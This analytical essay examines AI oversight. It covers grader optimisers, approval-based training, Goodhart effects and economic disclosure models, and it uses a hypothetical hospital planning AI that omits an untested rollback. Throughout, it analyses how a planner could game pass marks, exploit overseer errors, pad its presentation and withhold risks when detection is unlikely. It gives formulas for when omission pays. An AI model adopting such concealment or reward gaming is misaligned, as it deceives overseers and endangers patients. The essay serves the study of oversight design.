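Shah agreed that an argument of this form is usually strong evidence for the design with fewer problems. He thought it fails here because both problems have the same underlying cause, which is that people find it hard to evaluate a model's plans accurately. If designers can't do this, they will reinforce the wrong values, and if they can, they already have a robust grader. He asked for a story in which a grader optimiser fails but an agent with instilled values doesn't fail in an analogous way.

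He admitted that his reasoning was loose. Perhaps an 80% solution to the evaluation problem is good enough to instil decent values, while a grader optimiser needs 99% or more. This is probably the crux. A grader that is right 99% of the time is of limited use against an agent searching for the other 1%, and the grader's errors matter more as the agent gets better at searching. Shah's standard of "robust enough" looks attainable if the planner is not much more capable than the people who check it, as in the hospital, but Turner's worry is much more serious if the planner is far more capable.

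Foster conceded that it wasn't obvious which design was more promising, but he still preferred the agent with its own values, because a grader optimiser under close inspection would be safe only while the inspection kept working, and it would not aim to keep the inspection in place. Shah said that if forced to choose he would pick grader optimisers, because people don't yet know exactly what they want an AI to value, and a grader can give its highest score to a plan that helps them work that out. He expected that some other design would eventually suit such tasks better than either. The two agreed that their views had basically converged.

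Turner had sketched a program for an agent that values diamonds: it repeatedly proposes changes to a plan and keeps those it predicts will yield more diamonds. Shah thought this looked just like an agent optimising a grader. Turner answered that the agent uses its evaluations to choose plans without aiming at high evaluations. He added that it would also come up with different plans, because its training had taught it about diamonds and not about how to satisfy a diamond-grader. But he admitted that he was still somewhat confused about where to draw the line between the two kinds of agent. Shah replied that without a definition that covered approval-directed agents and excluded Turner's program, he could not say which step of the argument he rejected. Turner later reread his essay and still considered it a useful, medium-sized insight.

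Shah expected that most AI systems in the near to medium term would have direct goals, even if their developers trained them with elaborate forms of human evaluation. Turner agreed, and said that thankfully such methods won't produce grader optimisers.

### What training rewards and what the planner aims at

Two claims are easy to confuse. The first is that approval training makes whatever the overseer rates highly more frequent, including proposals rated highly by mistake. The second is that the trained planner aims for approval and so looks for the overseer's mistakes. Turner's argument assumes an agent that already aims for approval. He explicitly excluded the ordinary practice of grading an agent during training, because he thinks reward changes how a system makes decisions without necessarily making it want reward.

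Training can favor proposals that benefit from an overseer's mistakes even if the planner never looks for those mistakes. Suppose the planner writes thousands of proposals during training. Some happen to mention that a safeguard is untested, and these score slightly lower than the rest. The algorithm makes such mentions less common, and after enough rounds the planner routinely leaves them out. The planner doesn't need any idea of who the overseer is or what they overlook at any stage.

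Foster's example of direct goals comes from the kind of training Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, when people compared clips of a simulated robot and it learned to do a backflip. The raters' judgments shaped the robot's behaviour, but it presumably learned how to do a backflip, not how to track its raters.

A system's behaviour in familiar situations may not show which of the two it has learned. Foster pointed to CoinRun, a simple video game that researchers use to train agents. If the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, an agent that has learned to reach the coin behaves the same as one that has learned to reach the right-hand end, until somebody moves the coin.

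Something similar would happen in the hospital if the head of IT started asking, for every proposal, when staff had last tested the rollback. A planner with a habit of not mentioning that safeguards are untested has no reason to lie, and further training with the new question should weaken the habit. A planner that aims for approval would learn from the question what its overseer checks. It would deal with the rollback and look for something else that the head of IT doesn't ask about. Developers can find a fixed habit by checking a sample of past proposals against the records, but it would be much harder to catch a planner whose omissions change whenever the checks do.

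Approval training need not produce a planner that aims for approval, but it could. If one overseer skims appendices and another skims schedules, a planner that can work out what each of them misses will outscore one that treats them the same way. Training across many overseers and tasks therefore rewards a planner for modelling its overseer, which is most of what a grader optimiser needs to be able to do. The training method alone is not enough to tell how far a given planner has come to aim for approval.

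Christiano had considered this danger in his 2014 essay, where he proposed that Arthur should also choose his internal steps, such as which calculation to perform next, according to what Hugh would approve. This Arthur would not exploit errors in Hugh's ratings, because Hugh would not approve of the thinking that led to the exploit. Christiano at first doubted that developers could get such an agent by training a system as a black box, where they see only its behaviour, but he later added a note saying that they probably could.

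### Ngo's doubts about short-sighted training

Richard Ngo's 2020 arguments against myopic training also concern what an agent learns internally. Ngo argued that if a short-sighted agent's reward includes a forecast of distant results, the agent has to learn which actions lead to good long-term results, so it may end up reasoning about distant consequences much as an ordinarily trained agent does. He couldn't identify a clear safety benefit, and he expected a considerable drawback, because people find it much easier to judge what has happened than to predict what will happen.

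Later experiments with MONA answer part of this. MONA prevented hacks that depended on later rewards reinforcing an earlier step. Ngo revised his essay after discussing it with Shah, because he had conflated rewarding an action for its predicted consequences with reinforcing it through rewards that arrive after the consequences have happened. MONA depends on this distinction. But its theorem covers only the incentives that training creates, so it does not address Ngo's point about the reasoning an agent acquires.

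The hospital's planner must think carefully about Sunday and Monday to write a proposal that deserves approval on Thursday. The same understanding of the weekend would let it predict which omissions nobody will notice. This makes it able to deceive the head of IT but gives it no reason to, and a planner without this understanding would be useless to the hospital. Ngo's preference for judging real results would not help much with the rollback, which isn't tested if the weekend goes smoothly.

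### When the planner knows more than its overseer

Both claims become much less worrying if the overseer knows everything the planner knows, a condition Christiano named in 2016 when he described the problem of informed oversight. Such an overseer can reward the planner adequately, but being cleverer than the planner is not enough. A professor may be far more able than a student and still give a high mark to an essay copied from an obscure book, because only the student knows where the text came from.

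Shah used informed oversight to explain part of the appeal of Turner's position. Suppose an AI proposes to synthesise a DNA sequence and release it into a pond. A grader who sees only this plan can't tell what the sequence is for, but the AI that chose it probably can. An agent that judges its plans by its own values therefore has the relevant information automatically. Shah granted this for an agent that already has the right values, but thought that the overseer's lack of information is a problem again while developers are instilling those values. If developers reward a picture of diamonds, they do so because they don't know that it is a picture, although the agent does.

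The head of IT could be the best database engineer in the country and still approve the migration plan, because they haven't read the log. Giving them the log would fix this omission. But a planner working on a larger job may read thousands of documents, and the overseer can't read them all. Somebody has to pick out the few that would change the overseer's decision. The planner is in the best position to do this because it has read them, but its reward depends on that decision.

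## What does a stricter approval standard reward?

An overseer who suspects that proposals leave things out will probably become stricter in one of several ways. The head of IT could raise the pass mark, so that a migration plan needs nine points out of ten instead of seven. They could check more, for example by reading the maintenance log or asking an engineer to try the rollback. Or they could take off more points for each risk that a proposal admits.

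A higher pass mark requires a planner to score higher on whatever the overseer already measures, while better checks change what is measured. A heavier penalty for risk affects only the risks the overseer knows about, and much of what the overseer knows comes from the planner.

The effect also depends on how the planner can respond. For simplicity, suppose a proposal's score is its safety plus its presentation, and the overseer sees only the total.

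### Choosing among plans that already exist

Strictness works best on a planner that doesn't respond at all. Suppose the planner has finished training and writes many plans, and the head of IT approves those that score at least T. Safety s and presentation p vary independently from plan to plan. Each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average safety of the approved plans is then

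E[s | s + p ≥ T] = φ(T/√2) / (√2 · (1 − Φ(T/√2)))

where φ is the height of the bell curve at a given point and Φ is the share of it to the left of that point. With a pass mark of 1, 24% of plans pass and their average safety is 0.92. With a pass mark of 3, only 1.7% pass, but their average safety is 1.75. In both cases half of the average score is presentation, yet the higher pass mark still picks out safer plans.

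This assumes that the hospital can discard 58 drafts for each one it approves, and that very large evaluation errors almost never happen. Suppose instead that one plan in a hundred contains something that completely fools the overseer, such as a false claim that the software supplier has certified the rollback, and that this is worth 10 points of presentation. The average safety of the approved plans is then 0.88 with a pass mark of 1, 1.10 with a pass mark of 3, and 0.05 with a pass mark of 5. Hardly any other plan reaches 5 points, so nearly all the plans approved at that mark are ones that fooled the overseer.

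A pass mark well above 10 would begin to select for safety again, unless even larger errors are possible. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that, under some technical conditions, if the evaluation error is heavy-tailed and independent of a plan's real value, and real value takes extreme values much less often, the average real value of the approved plans falls back to the average of all plans as the pass mark rises. If the error instead has a sufficiently light tail and real value has no upper limit, the average real value of the approved plans grows without limit.

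Whether the evaluator's errors are independent of an option's true value matters as much as how heavy the errors' tails are. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the evaluator judges very good and very bad options perfectly but makes moderate errors about middling ones. A very high score is then much more likely to come from a middling option that the evaluator overrated than from an excellent one. Although the errors have light tails and average out to zero, the average value of the approved options never exceeds 1, however high the pass mark.

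The main result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* is that a common safeguard in RLHF can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. Developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence, a measure of how much the trained model's output distribution differs from the original model's. A model can behave almost exactly as before but very occasionally produce an output with an enormous mistaken score. This can make its average reward arbitrarily high while barely increasing the KL divergence, without making the model any more useful.

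The evidence on whether real evaluators have heavy tails is mildly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, which are learned stand-ins for human raters. One model's scores on 16,000 ordinary chatbot outputs looked roughly normal. A search for text that this model would score too highly found nothing above 2.24, compared with 0.33 for typical output. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, though. The researchers also think that real errors probably depend on quality, so light tails are not enough to make a high pass mark safe.

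### A planner that adapts to the pass mark

Training changes which plans the planner writes. Suppose a plan's score is its real safety s plus its presentation p, and training reaches a total score of T in the easiest way it can. Let the difficulty of finding improvements be 2s² for safety and p²/2 for presentation. The next unit of safety then adds 4s to the difficulty, and the next unit of presentation adds p. Total difficulty is lowest when these are equal, so p = 4s and one fifth of T is real safety. Raising the pass mark from 1 to 3 makes the plans safer, with s rising from 0.2 to 0.6, but four fifths of every extra point is presentation.

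The result is worse if presentation doesn't become harder to add. Suppose each unit of presentation always takes 2 units of effort, perhaps because another reassuring paragraph takes about as much work as the last one. Safety earns points with less effort until the effort per additional unit of safety, 4s, reaches 2 at s = 0.5. After that, presentation always takes less effort, so a pass mark of 1 and a pass mark of 100 both produce plans with a safety of 0.5.

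Now suppose better checks halve the effect of presentation, so that each unit adds only half a point. If each additional unit of presentation takes more effort than the last, the share of safety rises from one fifth to one half. If every unit takes the same effort, the limit on safety doubles from 0.5 to 1.

| Pass mark | Safety when presentation gets harder to add | The same, with better checks | Safety when presentation has a constant cost | The same, with better checks |
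|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Better checks don't always reduce the effort spent on presentation. If the pass mark is 3 and each extra unit of work takes more effort than the last, the planner produces 2.4 units of presentation under the old checks and 3 under the better ones, because it still has to reach the pass mark and each unit of presentation now counts for less. An overseer who saw more polished proposals after improving the checks might wrongly conclude that the checks had failed.

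*Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* (Gans and Kominers, 2026) reports a similar effect with a different cause in markets where people can game the measure used to judge them. When the score sets a price, such as a wage or the terms of a loan, and gaming accounts for most of the variation in scores, making the measure somewhat harder to game can increase gaming, because the market trusts the measure more and so rewards a high score more. When the score only decides who gets a fixed number of places, the paper finds that making the measure harder to game always lowers average gaming. This suggests that better checks are more dependable when an overseer picks the best of several proposals, as in Drexler's open agency, than when the planner's reward grows with its score.

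The cost functions here are invented, and nobody has measured them for a real planner. The outcome depends on whether the next unit of safety takes the planner more effort than the next unit of presentation. If the hospital's planner can add a rollback test by writing one line and leaving the work to the technicians, safety may take less effort, and a higher pass mark will then produce more of it. If the remaining risks take real ingenuity to remove, the planner will probably improve its presentation instead.

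### A planner with limited effort

A planner may also have a fixed amount of effort, such as limited computation or pages. Suppose it has ten hours to divide between safety and presentation. Each hour on safety earns one point, and each hour on presentation earns two. With a pass mark of 10, the planner can spend all its time on safety. With a pass mark of 14, it must spend at least four hours on presentation, and with a pass mark of 20, it must spend all ten. Each point the overseer adds above 10 reduces the time available for safety by one hour.

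Better checks have the opposite effect. If they cut the return on presentation to half a point an hour, the planner can reach 10 only by spending all ten hours on safety. But then no plan can reach 14, so an overseer who improves the checks may also have to lower the pass mark.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out the general version of this problem for human workers in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and written expression in favour of the basic skills on the test. In a footnote, they mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

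If an employer can measure only one of two tasks, and the worker doesn't mind risk, the best reward for the measured task is

B₁ − B₂ · (C₁₂/C₂₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more work on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the worker's costs, is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. Suppose the hospital can easily check the accuracy of the schedule but not how hard the planner looked for risks. If a better schedule is worth 1, a better search for risks is worth 3, and each unit of work on the schedule displaces half a unit of searching, the best reward for the schedule is 1 − 3 × ½, or −0.5. The hospital would do better not to reward schedules at all, even though it wants accurate ones.

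Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that a fixed wage can be better than performance pay, even where good measures exist. In one of their examples, a homeowner could pay a builder extra for finishing a renovation on time. If the owner also needs careful work and can't measure it, the bonus draws all the builder's attention to speed. The result assumes that people will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks. A planner has only the willingness its earlier training gave it, so removing the reward is riskier than it is with people.

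Holmström and Milgrom's other suggestion transfers better. An employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by reducing the rewards for whatever competes with it. The head of IT could require every proposal to use the same short form, so that extra polish earns little. They also found that it is better to give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another. In the hospital, one system could write the schedule and another could look for risks, so that marks for the schedule would not draw effort away from the search for risks.

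Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, applied the multitask model to AI systems. A plan has N qualities, of which the overseer evaluates only K. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how far the system's behaviour follows the evaluation instead of what its designers value. The system gives a quality with true value w and evaluation weight r the weight λr + (1 − λ)w if the overseer evaluates it, and (1 − λ)w if not. Suppose two qualities are equally valuable, the overseer evaluates only one of them, with r = w, and λ is one half. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the system will spend one fifth of its effort on the unevaluated quality, although one half would be best.

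They present underinvestment in unevaluated qualities as unavoidable under any training method, because they assume that the evaluation always misses some qualities. They argue that a single overall score doesn't solve this because it compresses everything into one number. But in their own model, a score that gave every quality its true weight would cause no distortion, so the difficulty is getting the weights right.

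Wang and Huang also argue that checking gets harder as systems use more tools, because tools can interact in pairs. Ten tools make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools, the share of qualities that the evaluation covers shrinks towards zero. This count doesn't reflect how much each quality matters, so a hospital with a few well-chosen checks may be well protected.

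The remaining worry is a conjecture, only partly proved, that beyond some level of capability a system might gain more by making its work harder to evaluate than by improving it. The overseer's checks would then become less effective as the planner improved. Below that level, improving the checks is a more dependable way to be strict than only raising the pass mark, because better checks reduce what the planner gains from presentation, while a higher pass mark alone doesn't change it.

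### Why a higher bar can still keep bad plans out

These models leave out one of the main reasons for high standards, which is that they discourage people with bad proposals from applying. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) considers a regulator who approves drugs based on trials that companies pay for. If the regulator accepts weaker evidence, companies run more trials of drugs that are less likely to work. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) likewise describes a good threshold as one at which a company with an ineffective drug would expect to lose money by applying. But when trial costs rise faster than expected revenue, a more lenient threshold can make a company less likely to pass.

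A failed proposal doesn't lower a planner's reward unless training penalizes it. Suppose that approval gives a reward of 1, rejection gives −4, and saying that no acceptable plan is available gives 0. Submitting a plan then raises the planner's expected reward only if the chance of approval is above 80%. This would discourage weak proposals, but a planner that is confident of fooling the overseer would still submit its plan.

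*Testing under Information Manipulation* (Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun, 2021) models a manager who sets a test for job candidates, where unfit candidates can work to look fit or give up. In one example, the pass mark s runs from 0 to 1, and an unfit candidate puts s(1 − s) effort into looking fit. This effort rises from 0.16 when s is 0.2 to 0.25 when s is 0.5, then falls back to 0.16 when s is 0.8, because candidates don't need to cheat on an easy test and cheating on a very hard one isn't worth the effort.

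The best pass mark therefore depends on how many candidates are likely to be fit and which ones respond to the standard. If only unfit candidates change their behaviour, a manager should set a harsher standard than the evidence alone would justify when she expects most candidates to be unfit, and a softer one when she expects most to be fit. If the standard mainly affects how hard fit candidates work to prove themselves, she should do the opposite. For a hospital, tightening the standard from lax to moderate could be the worst choice, because candidates would then have a reason to work on presentation and a chance of succeeding through it.

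Researchers also game a pass mark when they repeat an experiment until the result looks significant. *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values* (McCloskey and Michaillat, 2020) calculates how high the threshold must be once researchers respond to it. For a common two-sided test at the 5% level, the critical value rises from 1.96 to 2.57. The correction works because each repetition has the same small, independent chance of a false positive, and a deadline eventually stops the researcher. It amounts to dividing the 5% by the expected number of attempts, which is about five.

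The method suits a planner that submits random variations until one passes. By the same rule, a thousand attempts would require a critical value of about 4.06, which is higher but not unattainable. The method doesn't suit a planner that has learned in training what gets approved, because its next proposal is much more likely than a random one to fool the overseer.

### Relying less on evidence that the planner controls

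A high score becomes less informative when more depends on it. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) modelled people who differ in both their natural behaviour and their skill at gaming. As the stakes rise, their actions reveal more about gaming ability and less about natural behaviour. The head of IT would then learn more from a polished proposal about the planner's skill at writing proposals than about the migration.

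A companion paper by the same economists, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), calculates how much weight a decision should give to data that people can manipulate. In its worked example, a decision-maker who ignores manipulation gives the data a weight of 1, and one who keeps adjusting the weight to fit people's latest behaviour settles at about 0.68. The best weight is lower still, about 0.59, because people then manipulate less and the data is more informative. The average squared error for a weight β is (1 − β)² + β⁴, which is 1 for a weight of 1, 0.32 for the adjusted weight and 0.29 for the best one. Ignoring the data, which means a weight of 0, also gives an error of 1.

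Once manipulation has fallen, the data in this example would justify a weight of 0.74, so the best rule would look like a mistake. An overseer following it would have to resist trusting good-looking proposals more. The calculation measures how strongly the decision responds to the score, so it doesn't directly show where a pass mark should be.

*Stakes and Signals* compares similar students in Brazil who took the same test either for school accountability, with little at stake for them, or for admission to the country's top universities. High stakes widened the score gap between richer and poorer students, probably because richer students prepared more. Yet the scores became better predictors of how students did at university. Preparing for a test may involve abilities that also help at university, and Frankel and Kartik had noted that their conclusion can reverse when the decision-maker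 values gaming ability itself. A planner that writes persuasive proposals may also be better at planning, but that does not ensure it will report an untested rollback.

In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) looked for the best test when an applicant can secretly falsify what the test measures, at a cost. The test they found sets a higher pass mark than the approver needs, and applicants who deserve approval exaggerate a little to reach it. It also gives undeserving applicants some chance of approval, which makes falsifying less worthwhile for them. A hospital using such a test would knowingly approve some unsafe plans, which is hard to defend when patients' records are at risk.

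The working-paper version, Skreta and Perez-Richet (2021), describes car makers that fitted devices to cheat emissions tests and banks that hide assets from stress tests. It also shows that when falsification is easy, even the best test approves the wrong cases, but when it is hard enough, the approver does as well as if they could see the truth. Better checks make falsification harder. A false claim about a rollback run is much harder to sustain with an engineer who insists on seeing the run than with a head of IT who only asks for a higher score.

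### Penalising admitted risks

A planner can avoid a penalty for the untested rollback by testing it or by not mentioning it. Doubling the penalty makes both responses more attractive by the same amount, so a heavier penalty doesn't favour testing, the safer response. Combining the penalty with a check does, because if the head of IT reads the log, the planner loses the points whether or not it mentions the rollback, unless it runs the test.

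## When does it pay a planner to leave risks out of its proposal?

Economists have studied a similar choice in companies. A chief executive who tells the board of directors more gets better advice, but also gives the directors more grounds to interfere. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, Adams and Ferreira (2005, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2007) work out when the chief executive will withhold information.

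### A chief executive and a board

In the model, a company has to choose a project y, and the best project for its owners is a number ε between 0 and 1. Nobody knows ε at the start. The chief executive knows which set of projects is relevant, and directors who know this too can work out ε. The owners' utility is

Uₛ = −(y − ε)²

and the chief executive's is

U_c = −(y − ε + g)² + χb

The bias g is the distance between the project the chief executive prefers and the one best for the owners. b is the value of control, and χ is 1 if the chief executive makes the final choice and 0 if the directors do.

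The directors want what the owners want, but monitoring reduces their payoff by π²/(2I), where π is the chance that they impose their own choice and I is their independence, from 0 to 1. The reduction is smaller for a more independent board because it finds it easier to confront the chief executive. The directors' best choice of π is I(σ²ε + g²) if they know the relevant projects and Ig² if they don't.

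The two variances measure the chief executive's uncertainty about ε. Without useful advice, the variance is σ²M, which equals 1/12. After advice from directors who know the relevant projects, it falls to σ²ε. Some uncertainty remains because directors who disagree with the chief executive about the project have a reason to keep their advice vague.

Disclosure therefore gains the chief executive σ²M − σ²ε through better advice. It also raises the chance of being overruled by Iσ²ε. Being overruled costs b, less a small gain of σ²ε because directors who know the facts choose more accurately. The chief executive discloses everything if the board's independence is at or below

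I′ = (σ²M − σ²ε) / (σ²ε(b − σ²ε))

and nothing if it is above. If b is no larger than σ²ε, the chief executive always discloses.

Suppose the bias g is 0.05. The model's formula for advice then gives σ²ε ≈ 0.016, compared with 0.083 for σ²M, so good advice removes about four fifths of the uncertainty. If control is worth b = 5, the chief executive will confide in a board only if its independence is below a threshold of about 0.85. If control is worth 10, the threshold falls to about 0.42. If control is worth less than about 4.2, the chief executive will tell even a fully independent board everything.

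Those values of b are very high. A value of 5 is sixty times the average loss from choosing a project with no advice. The chief executive has to value control this much for concealment to be worthwhile because the directors in the example seldom interfere, and even a fully independent board that knows the facts overrules the chief executive less than 2% of the time. When the two sides disagree more, concealment is worthwhile at lower values of b. With a bias of 0.2, a b of just 1 brings the threshold down to about 0.39.

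The owners choose the board knowing all this. Adams and Ferreira find that if the threshold is 1 or more, the owners appoint a fully independent board and the chief executive tells it everything. If the threshold is lower, they appoint either a board just friendly enough that the chief executive tells it everything, or a fully independent board that the chief executive tells nothing.

A strict board that hears nothing from the chief executive makes sense if the directors would probably learn the facts anyway. Let c be the chance that only the chief executive knows them. With b = 10, the strict board is better for the owners only if c is below about 0.3% when the bias is 0.05, or below about 32% when the bias is 0.2. A strict overseer who hears nothing from the planner can therefore be the right choice, but only with good independent sources of information. Adams and Ferreira similarly conclude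 that making boards more independent does not improve governance enough unless the directors also get better access to information.

The owners can also separate advice from monitoring. Many European companies have one board that manages and another that supervises. If the managing board only advises, and passes nothing on, the chief executive can safely be open with it. The owners can then make the supervisory board as strict as they like, although it will usually know less. In the model, a single board is better when the chief executive places little value on control, because the board can use what it hears for both jobs. Two boards are better once that value passes a certain level.

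In the hospital, the planner could discuss its draft with a database engineer who has no part in scoring it and doesn't report to the head of IT. The engineer might learn that the rollback is untested and suggest testing it on Friday afternoon. But if the planner ignored the suggestion, the head of IT would approve the plan without hearing about the problem.

### Later board models and the evidence from companies

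Later models add ways to encourage openness without weakening the board. In *The Many Dials of Corporate Governance*, Chen, Guay and Lambert (2019) give the manager a share of the project's results. The manager knows one number, x, and the board may find another, y, but only if the manager discloses x. The project is worth doing if x + y is at least 1, but the manager gets a private benefit δ from going ahead whether or not it is worth doing.

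A manager who hears nothing from the board should go ahead if x is at least ½, but one with a private benefit δ and a share β of the results goes ahead if x is at least ½ − δ/(2β). If δ is 0.2 and β is ½, the threshold is 0.3, so the manager approves some projects that aren't worth doing. A larger share brings the threshold closer to ½ but never reaches it. The share also makes the manager more willing to consult the board, because the manager gains from choosing well. Chen and colleagues find that a smaller share is enough to get the manager to talk to an expert board, since its advice is worth more.

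In Baldenius, Meng and Qiu's model, summarised in *Biased Boards* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, directors can investigate for themselves as well as listen to the chief executive. Owners should lean towards a friendly board, which will hear more, when the chief executive knows a great deal, and towards a hostile one, which will investigate harder, when the chief executive knows little. The hospital's planner has read far more than the head of IT, which in this model favours a friendly overseer. But the model also predicts that boards should be less friendly when directors can get information easily, and a maintenance log is easy to read.

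The evidence from real companies is indirect. Baldenius, Meng and Qiu cite studies that link friendly boards with successful chief executives and with long tenure. Both findings fit their model if successful or long-serving chief executives know more. But success or long tenure might also give a chief executive the power to choose friendly directors. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2010) warn about this problem in their survey *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance*, because who sits on a board and what the board does are determined together, so many studies measure both at once.

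Adams and Ferreira expected it would be hard to test how much managers tell their boards. They cite a finding that German companies with equal numbers of employee and shareholder representatives on the supervisory board trade at a 31% discount to companies where employees hold a third of the seats. The finding fits their claim that a supervisory board should share the owners' aims, but it isn't evidence about disclosure. The friendly-board model is best read as a careful account of an incentive that may exist, and nobody knows how large that incentive is.

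### Silence as bad news

An older line of economics concludes nearly the opposite, that a strict and suspicious audience gets the whole truth. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considers a monopolist selling boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and can't lie, because buyers can count them later, but may say as little as they like. A buyer who reads "at least six apples" should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. Buyers should likewise conclude that a box with no label is empty. The seller foresees this and states the exact number.

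In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who may withhold facts about a product but can't misstate them. If the buyer can detect that something is missing, they assume the worst, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. Economists call this unravelling because one seller after another stops benefiting from silence.

Suppose the hospital's planner has a plan whose risk of losing records is equally likely to be 1%, 2%, 3% or 4%, and that the plan scores higher when the head of IT expects a lower risk. If the planner always omitted the risk, the head of IT would expect the average, 2.5%, so the planner would do better to disclose a risk of 1% or 2%. An omitted risk would then have to be 3% or 4%, and the head of IT would expect 3.5%, so the planner would disclose a 3% risk too. The planner would then gain nothing by omitting a 4% risk, because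 the head of IT would infer it from the omission.

This does not contradict the friendly-board model, because the hidden information there is different. The chief executive's knowledge of the relevant projects is neither good nor bad news about the company. Sharing it only lets the directors investigate and interfere, so they have no worst case to assume when the chief executive says nothing. The risk of losing patient records is plainly bad news, so the head of IT can assume the worst about a plan that doesn't mention it.

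Disclosure under this pressure can also do harm. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes an AI that knows whether the person it defends is strong or weak and can prove it to a possible attacker. When the person is strong, the AI gains by proving it, so the attacker takes silence as a sign of weakness and attacks. On average, the person would be better off without the AI. A hospital that wants candid proposals should therefore also control who reads them.

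### Where the unravelling stops

The argument depends on the overseer knowing that the planner has something to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release wouldn't harm the business. His answer depends on the possibility that the manager doesn't have the information. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes it as a common theme in the field that unravelling fails when nobody else knows how much evidence the sender has and the sender can't prove that there is no more.

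In the four-plan example, suppose there is a 50% chance that the planner never found out the risk of its plan. A proposal that omits the risk then often comes from a planner that doesn't know it, and the head of IT can't tell when a planner is withholding a risk of 3% or 4%. The head of IT's best estimate for any plan with no stated risk is about 2.8%, so omitting the risk makes those two plans look safer than they are. The table shows how this changes with the chance that the planner doesn't know the risk.

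| Chance that the planner doesn't know its plan's risk | Risks the planner gains by hiding | Expected risk of a silent plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 4% |
| 10% | 4% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 3% and 4% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 3% and 4% | 2.6% |

In a later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye shows that a firm withholds less as investors become more likely to know whether it had received information. This suggests a remedy, which is for the hospital to automatically record which files the planner opens. If the record shows that the planner read the maintenance log, the planner can't pass off its silence about the log's contents as ignorance. The head of IT can check this without reading the maintenance log, but somebody has to realise that the log matters.

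An approve-or-reject decision also weakens the argument. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) notes that a sender may be able to withhold information when the receiver has only a few possible actions. Suppose the hospital accepts any plan with an expected risk of 2.5% or less. If none of the four proposals states its risk, the average is exactly 2.5%, so the head of IT approves them all. Disclosing the 1% risk would gain nothing, because that plan is approved anyway. The 3% and 4% plans are approved too, although their risks are above the limit.

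A stricter limit helps here, because a hospital that accepts a risk of no more than 2% rejects a plan that doesn't state its risk. But the planner can still truthfully say the risk is "no more than 3%" whenever it is 1%, 2% or 3%. Those average 2%, so the head of IT approves even a 3% plan, which they would have refused had they known the exact risk. The planner has to be precise about the safer plans only if the head of IT takes "no more than 3%" to mean exactly 3%.

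Both ways of reading the phrase can be stable, meaning that neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds that this is common. In the games it studies, full disclosure is one stable outcome. Any outcome the sender could have achieved by committing in advance to a rule about what to reveal is also stable, at least approximately. An overseer who wants full disclosure therefore needs to decide beforehand how to read vague statements, and keep to that decision.

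Some claims can't be checked at all. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure, with a promise that it will make the buyer happy. For quality that buyers can't verify, he suggests a warranty against something they can observe, such as a car breaking down. Buyers then become suspicious of any seller who offers less than full cover. The equivalent for a planner would be a penalty if the move fails, but that is outcome feedback, which approval-based training gives up. The share of results in Chen and colleagues' model also depends on outcome feedback.

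Disclosing a risk may also have a downside, such as using up space in a proposal with a page limit. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that a downside stops unravelling only if it outweighs the benefit of disclosing. A limit on how much the reader can take in does more damage. Milgrom shows that if the buyer can absorb only k facts, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the k most favourable ones. The buyer correctly assumes that the rest are no better than the worst fact reported, but never learns what they are. If the planner has read two thousand documents and the head of IT has time for ten facts, the head of IT should decide which ten questions the proposal must answer.

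Finally, the overseer may be too trusting. If the head of IT always treats silence as an average risk of 2.5%, the planner gains by hiding risks of 3% and 4%. People seem to make a similar mistake. In a laboratory game described in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders chose whether to disclose information that receivers would act on. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. An earlier version of the study found that receivers judged better after seeing how often senders at each quality level had disclosed. A hospital could collect similar figures by auditing old proposals and counting how many omitted a known risk.

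### What carries over to a trained planner

A trained planner has no career to protect, and nothing in approval-based training requires it to enjoy control. What matters is which proposals earned more reward. Suppose a proposal that mentions the untested rollback scores D, and one that omits it scores S if nobody notices and C if the head of IT finds out. If they find out with probability q, omission earns more on average when

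q < (S − D) / (S − C)

Suppose the planner's reward is 0.8 for an omission that goes unnoticed (S), 0.6 for disclosing the risk (D) and 0.2 for an omission that is caught (C). Omitting the risk then gives a higher expected reward if the head of IT catches fewer than one in three omissions. If they become stricter about disclosed risks and cut D to 0.4, omission becomes more attractive, and they have to catch two in three to remove the incentive. If they instead keep D at 0.6 and become stricter about omissions, cutting C to −0.2, they only have to catch one in five.

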